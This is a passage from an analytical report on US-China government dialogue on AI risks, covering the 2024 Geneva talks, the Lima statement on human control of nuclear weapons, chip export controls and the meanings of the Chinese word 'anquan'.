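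This last explanation is the most plausible because the readouts support it. The Chinese ministry's text focused on principles, global governance, the United Nations and development, while officials in Washington had promised an exchange on technical risks. Center's complaint about scripts is also plausible, but it describes how China conducts diplomacy in general and doesn't report anything a delegate said in Geneva. The Americans also had little room to improvise because they had ruled out collaboration, deliverables and any discussion of changing their own controls.

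Bloomberg's account can be consistent with the later ones. Chinese officials could share the old fear that a computer error might start a nuclear war without believing that an AI system might one day escape its makers' control. They quite likely took the first danger seriously and treated the second as an academic question. They certainly brought up export controls, because their own government published that fact, but it is doubtful that they refused to discuss anything else first. All the participants who have spoken under their own names are Americans, and the fullest Chinese account is still a readout of a few paragraphs.

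### First assessments, May and June 2024

Hardly anyone had expected an agreement, so the first commentators mostly debated the value of meeting at all. During the talks, Jason Glassberg, co-founder of the security company Casaba Security, told the Associated Press that he expected a get-to-know-you session with few concrete results, but he thought it important for both governments to realise how much they could lose if someone turned AI into a weapon. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also welcomed the talks. In an Associated Press report carried by the Antelope Valley Press (2024), he called frank discussion of AI safety "vitally important" because accidents with AI could have severe consequences.

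Harjani's commentary of 21 May made the most careful case in favour. He conceded that both governments had set low expectations, but he thought it a good sign that they had met at all, given how tense relations had been, and he valued the precedent. He wanted the next round to take up human control over nuclear use. China's stockpile had grown from 410 warheads to about 500 in a year, by one published estimate, and the two countries had some common ground on the principle of human control. He also thought the talks might end early, either because a quarrel over export controls or something unrelated to AI derailed them or because a second Trump administration suspended them from 2025.

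Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies in Washington was more generous. He told the state newspaper *China Daily* that the meeting deserved to be called "constructive" because it had opened a channel on an issue that would need long-term coordination (Xu and Yang 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*). His assessment went further than what either government had announced, since on 15 May neither had named a person or office for the other to contact.

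Chinese commentators praised the talks and blamed Washington for their limits. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University's CISS told Xu and Yang that the new mechanism could reduce misunderstanding, but that American containment was making dialogue harder. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the officials' remarks at the 10 May briefing, together with the administration's latest moves, suggested that American hardliners would not change their attitude.

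Both newspapers belong to the state, and neither was likely to quote a Chinese expert who criticized China's delegation. But their complaint about timing had some substance. On 8 May, members of both parties in the House of Representatives had proposed a bill that would let the government restrict exports of AI systems, and Reuters had reported that the administration was considering limits on China's access to the most advanced American models. The United States was therefore preparing to extend its restrictions from chips to software in the same weeks that it was inviting China to talk about the risks of AI.

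Sceptics judged the meeting by its results. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published its translation of the Chinese readout under the verdict "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". China-US Focus noted in June that the meeting had produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, but added that nobody had expected any and that both governments seemed satisfied. *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024), published on 28 May, compared the meeting with the two governments' talks on climate and energy on 8 and 9 May, less than a week before Geneva, which had produced a commitment to continue technical work. Despite their quarrels, the two governments could evidently commit to further work when they had an established subject to work on.

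Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, told the Associated Press that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks "continue into the future", in a remark quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. Her test did not depend on the readouts, and it was sensible for a meeting whose organisers had promised only an exchange of views. A first session can reasonably be spent on introductions and complaints if a second one follows. By the middle of May, neither government had said whether or when there would be one.

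## After Geneva: no second round, and a statement on nuclear weapons

American officials had expected the Geneva meeting to inform later rounds, but the two governments never announced a date for a second round. The best chance to arrange one came in late August 2024, when Sullivan flew to Beijing on the first visit to China by a US national security adviser since 2016.

### What each side promised in Beijing

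A senior official briefed reporters on 23 August, in a call the White House published as *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024). The official wanted concrete outcomes on all three Woodside promises: military communication, fentanyl and AI. On military communication, the official said there was still no channel between theatre commanders, the officers who run each country's forces in a region. On fentanyl, the administration wanted China to put more chemicals under legal control. On AI, the official said only that the topic was evolving rapidly and that the presidents would probably want to keep discussing it. The Americans did not publicly make any specific request about AI.

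Sullivan and Wang Yi talked on 27 and 28 August. The Chinese account is more definite than the American one. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry says important step taken with Sullivan visit* (2024) reports that Yang Tao, who had chaired the Chinese delegation in Geneva, told reporters the next day that the two sides had agreed to hold the round "in due course".

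The White House readout mentions "next steps" on AI safety and risk but no second round. At his press conference, however, Sullivan said the two sides had discussed "work towards another round" (the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024)). So both governments expected to meet again, though China described the meeting as agreed and the Americans described it as something to work on. Neither gave a date, and "an appropriate time" let either side wait indefinitely without breaking a promise.

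At the same press conference, a Chinese reporter asked Sullivan what the administration hoped to achieve by January. He named a stable relationship, counternarcotics and deeper military communication, then discussed Taiwan, the South China Sea and Russia, but left out AI. This is weak evidence of the government's priorities, but it is consistent with how little the official had said about AI on 23 August.

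China's foreign ministry had announced a second round of AI talks together with a video call between theatre commanders. The commanders held their call in September, but the AI delegations did not meet again under Biden.

### Why the second round did not happen

Neither government gave a public explanation, but the American election is the obvious one. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Stars and Stripes (2024) that China was "in a holding pattern" because it knew a new administration would take office in January. She thought Beijing was using Sullivan's visit to restate its positions in the hope of setting rules for Biden's successor.

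Waiting made sense for China. If Vice-President Kamala Harris won, the talks would probably continue anyway, and if Trump won, he might discard whatever the delegations had achieved. There was also little time, since the first round had taken 181 days to arrange and only 145 days separated the end of the Beijing talks from the inauguration. But the two governments had spent much of those 181 days deciding who should attend and what to discuss, and they would not have had to start from scratch a second time. The election made it easy to postpone the AI talks but did not require it, because the commanders' call and another summit still went ahead.

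China's anger over technology controls may have contributed to the lack of a second round. Wang urged Sullivan to end American "suppression" of Chinese science and technology. The American slogan for the controls was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on only a few technologies, but Yang complained to reporters that the yard had become limitless. However, no official on either side has said that China made a second round conditional on changes to the controls, and China had announced that it would take part in one.

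Sullivan saw less urgency in Beijing, which may also have mattered. He added in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that Xi and Wang had regarded the talks as a longer-term process. The US government does not seem to have been in a great hurry either. Probably neither side wanted a second round enough to fix a date before the US election, and after Trump won on 5 November, an American delegation would have represented an administration with only about eleven weeks left.

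### The wording agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, in Xi's hotel in Lima, where both were attending the APEC summit. According to the White House, they affirmed that it was necessary "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two governments' English texts side by side. The Chinese foreign ministry's text uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but the words that follow are identical.

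The two governments published matching sentences in separate readouts, though Sullivan has since called them a joint statement. Officials must have settled the wording beforehand. When a reporter suggested this and asked whether China had changed its position, Sullivan answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House transcript).

The rest of the two governments' passages on AI match less closely. The Americans reported that the presidents had affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety, and that both wanted to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese ministry left this out and kept only the more agreeable parts, on international cooperation and "AI for good". The statement on military AI therefore rests on the American account alone, unlike the one on nuclear weapons, which both governments reported.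 Both praised their "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI, but neither mentioned a second round, which China had reported as agreed less than three months earlier.

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, though the surrounding paragraph makes clear that AI is the subject. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made this explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control". On its own, the sentence would also rule out an automatic launch device that uses no AI.

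### How China came to agree

The United States had been asking for such a pledge for some time. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. He suggested making it through the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", Dean said in remarks quoted by Fox News, adding that Britain and France had joined the United States in saying so publicly.

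China did not take up the request at first. In July it suspended arms control consultations with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. In September China also declined to endorse a text on military AI from an international conference in Seoul. When a reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan of that refusal and asked what had changed, he said that only the Chinese could explain their decision.

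In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, published a year later, Sullivan (2026) gave two reasons why China had hesitated. Chinese officials were inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would publicly separate China from Moscow. This account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why China agreed in November 2024, and Chinese officials have not explained that either.

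### The decision and everything before it

The Lima sentence applies to the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. The word "maintain" implies that humans already made that decision in both countries, so neither government had to change anything. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of the weapons. He worried more about two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in either field, and he thought a basic principle was a good place to start.

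The American government had promised more on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, committing to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That would include much of the work of detecting an attack and preparing a response, which the Lima sentence does not mention.

In a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, an AI system that combines satellite and radar data reports with 99 per cent confidence that missiles are on their way. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and perhaps ten minutes remain by the time officers have briefed the president. Another AI program has compared thousands of possible targets and offers three plans for retaliation, with one marked as the most likely to limit the damage. The president chooses that plan. A human has made the decision, as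 the two governments said in Lima should happen, but AI has supplied the reason for acting, the options and the recommendation.

The figure of 99 per cent could also mislead the president badly. Suppose it means that the system detects 99 of every 100 real attacks, and that the system also gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. Suppose the chance of an attack beginning in any given hour, even in this crisis, is one in 100,000. Over ten million such hours, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, but when an event is extremely rare, most alarms from even a very good detector will be false.

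People lower in the chain of command can catch such errors. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because it showed so few missiles. A government could replace every officer in Petrov's position with software and still comply with the Lima sentence, as long as a person gave the final order.

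The sentence also leaves out conventional weapons, even where they could affect nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An American AI system selecting DF-26 launchers for a conventional strike might pick nuclear ones by mistake. Beijing could take the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal and have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in response.

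The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance or name a body to continue the work. Checking compliance would be difficult because, as Sullivan points out, inspectors can count warheads much more easily than algorithms. A breach of the principle they agreed on in Lima would be easy to define but very hard for the other side to detect.

### Did Geneva lead to Lima?

If the Geneva meeting helped produce the Lima sentence, the talks achieved more than their readouts suggest. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats the two as parts of one process. It calls the results of the bilateral talks modest and counts Lima as the most significant advance. The White House also linked them in its Lima readout, which described the AI passage as "building on" the earlier dialogue. Within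 days of the Geneva meeting, Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Japan Times, that officials from both sides had stressed there that they wanted to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war. That report is the best evidence for a connection, because it appeared six months before anyone knew what the presidents would agree to.

The dates suggest that the Lima statement was negotiated through a different channel from the Geneva talks. Sullivan wrote in January 2026 that the statement had taken more than a year to negotiate. A month later, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he said "nearly a year". By either count, the negotiation began months before Geneva. Biden's aides had said after Woodside that Sullivan would keep discussing AI and nuclear command with Wang, and the two men met in Bangkok in January 2024 and in Beijing that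 August. The Geneva delegations did not include a defence ministry, and neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its readout of that meeting. Sullivan had good reason to credit Geneva if it had contributed to the Lima statement, but he has written that the meeting "didn't produce any significant results". He added that the two sides had identified areas of risk that needed more work.

CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* took Sullivan's briefing in Lima as evidence that the two countries had held much deeper nuclear talks than outsiders had guessed. That is a lot to infer from one sentence and a few answers to reporters, since two governments can negotiate a short text for a long time without discussing either country's nuclear forces in detail.

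In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two governments had very little to negotiate, only the timing and setting of the announcement. In their view, the statement was not a formal agreement, and neither country's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's. They consider this a strength and suggest that later talks could work the same way, with each side announcing restraint that it already favours for its own reasons. They also write that the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI, which would strengthen the link with Lima, but they give no source, and the claim conflicts with both readouts and with what American officials said beforehand.

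They are right that the statement required almost no military concession. Washington had already made a broader promise, and nobody has produced evidence that Beijing planned to let AI launch its missiles. The diplomatic concession was larger for China, which had avoided this pledge at Woodside and again after Dean's request, and which had to take a different position from Russia to make it. If the pledge had required no concession, China could have agreed to it a year earlier and taken some credit.

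The statement probably came out of the talks between Sullivan and Wang and would have been possible without Geneva. The Geneva meeting may have helped a little by letting officials from several Chinese ministries hear the American concern in person. Sullivan valued the Lima agreement as a precedent, calling it "a breaking of the seal" and proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. The precedent would matter only if someone used it, and Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter in Lima asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

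### The gap of 2025

During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue. He recalled that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem particularly interested. According to Geopolitechs, many people had expected Trump to restart talks on AI safety, but his administration remained lukewarm, and the real bargaining over AI was about chip exports and computing power.

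Neither government announced a meeting of officials on AI safety in 2025. A September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review described a "two-year halt in official AI safety engagement", which fits the public record, since officials had last met on the subject in May 2024. Both governments did attend some of the same international meetings, including the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, where China signed the closing declaration and the United States refused to.

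The two governments also held trade talks in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur between May and October. Bessent and He Lifeng led these rounds, which were mostly about tariffs, rare earths and export controls. The talks affected AI because they covered materials and equipment the industry needs, but they did not address what AI systems might do once built.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting of Trump's second term. They agreed on a truce in which the United States lowered tariffs and China postponed new controls on rare earths and promised to buy soybeans. According to the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation, alongside telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House did not mention AI safety in its fact sheet on the deal. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips,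 though not Blackwell, the most advanced line from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

In Busan, the presidents did not revive the Geneva talks or publicly repeat the Lima sentence. Their governments did not return to the role of humans in military decisions until September 2026. But Bessent and He had developed a working relationship during the 2025 trade rounds, and they led the first session when AI returned to the official agenda.

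## Conflicting agendas: safety risks, development and chip controls

The talks may have produced little because Washington came to discuss the risks of advanced AI, while Beijing came to discuss development, the United Nations and American restrictions. The Geneva readouts support this explanation. Both governments had also put much of their positions in writing, so the evidence does not depend only on participants' memories of Geneva.

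### What China asked for

Xi announced his plan for international AI rules on 18 October 2023, four weeks before he met Biden at Woodside and a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), calls on countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but the phrase clearly covers American export controls. China supports discussions within the UN about creating an international body to govern AI, and it wants developing countries to have a larger voice.

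An American safety official could have agreed with many of China's other proposals. China wants testing based on a system's level of risk, human control over AI at all times, and joint efforts against misuse by terrorists. It also asks major powers to be prudent about military AI. China had a safety agenda, but it presented safety together with every country's right to develop the technology.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. He warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), published the same day, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". If AI is a public good, a country that limits chip sales is withholding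 something everyone has a claim to.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 (CADE, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026), which is awkward for China because it had wanted the UN to be the main channel. The members promise to follow the principles of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Even so, China will probably have more influence over an organisation based in Shanghai than it has over the General Assembly.

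In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. On either reading, Beijing could pursue its agenda in friendlier forums than talks with the United States.

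### What Washington asked for

The Biden administration was willing to discuss development at the UN but reserved the bilateral talks for risk. In March 2024 the United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. On 1 July, seven weeks after Geneva, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building capacity, meaning the skills and infrastructure that poorer countries need to use AI. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, counted the Chinese resolution's adoption by consensus among China's contributions to AI governance.

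Each government supported the other's resolution. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only civilian AI. The Chinese one also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing can cite against export controls, but it did not require Washington to issue any licences. The two governments could evidently endorse each other's priorities when doing so required no concessions.

According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety early in Trump's second term, so for a time the United States did not want the talks either. ChinaTalk says officials changed their minds because Anthropic's Mythos convinced them that dangerous capabilities already existed.

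The agenda Bessent described in May 2026 differed from Biden's. He wanted a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The paper notes that this directed attention to criminals and terrorists and away from what the two governments might do. That made the subject easier for Beijing to accept. But Bessent also said that Washington could hold talks because it was ahead, and that it would put American values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". China had been asking since 2023 for rules that all countries would write together.

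### How export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It can require one for a product, such as a chip above a certain performance level, or for a use, such as building a supercomputer. It can also require one for sales to a particular company by putting that company on its Entity List. Many of the controlled chips are made in Taiwan, but under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

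A licence requirement formally still allows exports that officials approve, so its effect depends largely on how they review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse almost all of them, while under "case-by-case review" an exporter has a real chance of approval.

BIS measures chips mainly by total processing performance. This is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

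### From a military rationale to technological superiority

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and the manufacture of advanced semiconductors, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarises. Nvidia then designed slower chips for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits. A year later BIS issued three more rules, described by the National Law Review, that restricted those chips, among other things. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states its aim as restricting China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces. That rule took effect on 17 November 2023, two days after Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI.

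Something similar happened after the presidents' last meeting, in Lima. Sixteen days later, on 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 companies and other bodies to the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). It also placed new controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 the departing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. Trump's officials announced in May that they would not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

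In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. China objected strongly. After Trump and Xi made their truce in Busan, BIS suspended this affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, with the option of extending the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Washington loosened its chip policy further on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the processing limit, with more than twice the H200's score. The exporter has to show that American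 customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent laboratory has to test samples in the United States. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to a Reuters report that the Fudan University researchers cite. Nvidia had not delivered any of these chips when the researchers published their analysis on 25 May.

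Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad, which controls on physical exports did not cover. On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the administration issued a rule to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million. That equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also require a licence, with an exception for American companies operating there.

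The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observed that Trump often makes threats about technology before meeting Xi. A quarrel in Washington may explain the timing better. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent therefore led both a department that helped write the rule and the American side in the AI talks.

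### The Chinese case for linkage

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. China has not published a complete argument for linking AI safety to chips, but its official texts and its scholars supply the parts:

1. A country needs advanced chips to develop advanced AI.
2. The American controls aim to hold back Chinese AI in general, and not only the Chinese military.
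3. A government that tries to hold back another country's AI cannot expect that country to trust its proposals for limiting AI.
4. Washington should therefore ease the controls if it wants progress on safety.

Few people dispute that advanced AI needs advanced chips, and American policy is based on that belief. But China is becoming less dependent on American chips. According to the Fudan researchers' figures, Chinese products made up more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025.

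The claim about American motives has become easier to defend. In 2023 BIS wrote about military modernisation, but its H200 rule refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the long-term aim as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, for both civilian and military purposes. American officials can reply that the same chips serve both purposes. A company could train a translation model on a cluster of H200s, and the army could later train a targeting system on it. That is a good reason for a broad control, but it doesn't reduce the effect on civilian AI.

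The argument about trust plausibly describes how officials think. Xiao warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult if each side treats every advance in AI as a loss for the other. The Fudan University researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the talks. Their point has some force because outsiders can see whether Nvidia delivers its chips, but not whether a diplomat means what he says about risk. Harjani likewise thought, in his RSIS commentary on Geneva, that talks on AI could not be completely isolated from the rest of the relationship.

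Governments don't need to trust each other's motives to work against a shared danger. Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, yet Washington and Moscow still cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. An American official who wants to keep China behind in AI can also sincerely want to keep a cyberweapon away from criminals, and a Chinese official only has to believe the second aim is sincere to cooperate on it.

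The weakest step in the argument is the one from distrust to a demand for concessions. Chinese banks and power stations are also vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks, so Beijing harms itself if it delays safety work to obtain chips. It also has not always made cooperation conditional on chips. China agreed to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons while US chip controls were in force, and in May 2026 it agreed to new talks although the controls had not been lifted.

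Trump said after the Beijing summit that China had not approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers think this confuses cause and effect. They object that the US government would take a share of the revenue, and that chips sent through American laboratories could be tampered with or given hidden backdoors. In their view, China will not accept conditional approval as a substitute for fair market access. These objections are understandable, particularly from a government building infrastructure it wants to rely on for years. But if approval to buy several hundred thousand advanced chips does not count as a gesture of good faith, it is hard to imagine one that an American president could offer and Congress would tolerate.

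### The American reply

Biden's officials answered that the controls were not up for negotiation. They regarded them as security measures, and trading them for concessions would invite China to doubt that they had ever been about security. The exchange would also be lopsided, because Washington could not take back chips it had allowed Nvidia to deliver, while Beijing could abandon a safety promise at any time. And if China received chips for attending one round of talks, it would have a reason to ask for more before the next.

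Some Americans want to tighten the controls during talks with China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, recommends a narrow safety dialogue together with controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", according to Domino Theory. He argues that a large lead would let the United States work out the regulations it considers best and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic makes a related argument. If Chinese models catch up, it expects companies in both countries to feel more pressure to release products quickly and to spend less time making them safe.

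Anthropic may be right about the pressure, but American companies also race one another, and a ban on selling chips to China would not stop that. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from tighter controls. McGuire's plan treats the dialogue as a way for the stronger side to impose its rules. Chinese officials who already suspect this will be less willing to take part the more openly Americans recommend it.

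Washington has traded its controls, which is the larger problem for the American reply that they are not for trade. It suspended the affiliates rule as part of the Busan truce over rare earths, then allowed sales of the H200. On 16 November 2026, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides of the matter. American officials can still say that the controls *should* not be for trade, or that the most advanced chips are not, but they can no longer accurately say that the controls in general are not.

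As far as the public record shows, Washington has not relaxed a control in return for a promise on AI safety. Rare earths gave Beijing a much better bargaining tool, because American factories needed them immediately, while the benefits of a safety dialogue were distant and uncertain. China therefore no longer needed AI talks to get a hearing about the controls, which may be one reason the governments could leave chips out of their AI talks in New York in September 2026.

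The dispute that November over remote access to advanced semiconductors is consistent with this. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the US rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States kept it (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry threatened to suspend the AI dialogue, and two days later Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen. Ng reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

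### One word for two kinds of danger

The Chinese word *anquan* usually covers both "safety" and "security". Engineers writing in English tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended harm, such as an AI system malfunctioning, and "security" for protection against people who mean harm, such as a thief who steals the model. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) gives the example of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's emphasis changed along with its name, but translating both names with *anquan* would hide the change. The paper proposes that Chinese engineers adopt a separate term, *anbaoxing*, for security.

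Diplomats have met this problem before, because the Russian word *bezopasnost* also means both "safety" and "security". *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out that negotiators working on nuclear risks first had to separate nuclear safety from nuclear security. It warns of similar confusion over what an agreement on "AI safety" would cover.

In Chinese politics, *anquan* has an even broader meaning. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official language in the United States, the European Union and China. It starts from the hypothesis that the Chinese term combines technical safety with national security and appears near words for stability and society, while "safety" in American documents appears near words such as robustness, reliability and bias.

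If the two governments agreed to test powerful AI models for *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both "safety" and "security", before release, American testers might check whether a model helps a user attack a power grid or tries to avoid being switched off. Chinese testers might check those things too, but also whether the model produces politically forbidden content, because China's rules for generative AI treat such content as a threat to the state. Both governments could truthfully say they had kept the agreement, even though their tests only partly overlapped.

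The broad meaning of *anquan* also affects whether the two sides see chip controls as part of a discussion of AI safety. In ordinary Chinese usage, a country that depends on foreign chips and could be cut off by its supplier has an *anquan* problem. A Chinese delegate could therefore reasonably think that a complaint about export controls was on topic, while an American delegate who had come to discuss runaway AI would see it as a change of subject. Both governments use national security in this broad way when it suits them. Washington cites it to justify its controls, and Xi, in his July 2026 speech, urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

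Language probably explains only a small part of the disagreement, though. Both governments employ good interpreters, and specialists have known about the problem for years. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China lists terminology and technical exchanges on testing among the narrow subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. It matters more whether the people using the word fear the same things. When Chinese AI developers published a pledge on testing their models, Scott Singer saw a "surprising consensus" with their American counterparts on the need for safeguards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the search for common ground but cautioned that China's view of AI's strategic importance could make the resemblance misleading.

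In the same July 2026 speech, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", one of the dangers Americans had raised in Geneva. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote for DigiChina that this was his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She was not sure he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the change to China's progress in AI. She wrote that officials could treat the safety of the most powerful models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but that by 2026 Chinese models were approaching the frontier.

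## Who was in the room and what they could decide

The delegations may also have lacked the people to do more than exchange positions. Diplomats can negotiate language on testing AI models without knowing whether the tests work, and engineers who do know usually can't make commitments for a government. Americans who took part in the Geneva talks have mostly made this complaint about China, but it applies to both governments.

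### Expertise without authority

Asia Society, a nonprofit based in New York, published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* in June 2026. The paper's central claim is that neither government has a single institution that can test frontier models, weigh the results against national security and industrial policy, and make officials carry out what diplomats agree to. The paper calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because, in both countries, the best testers have little power and the agencies that do have it are not built for testing.

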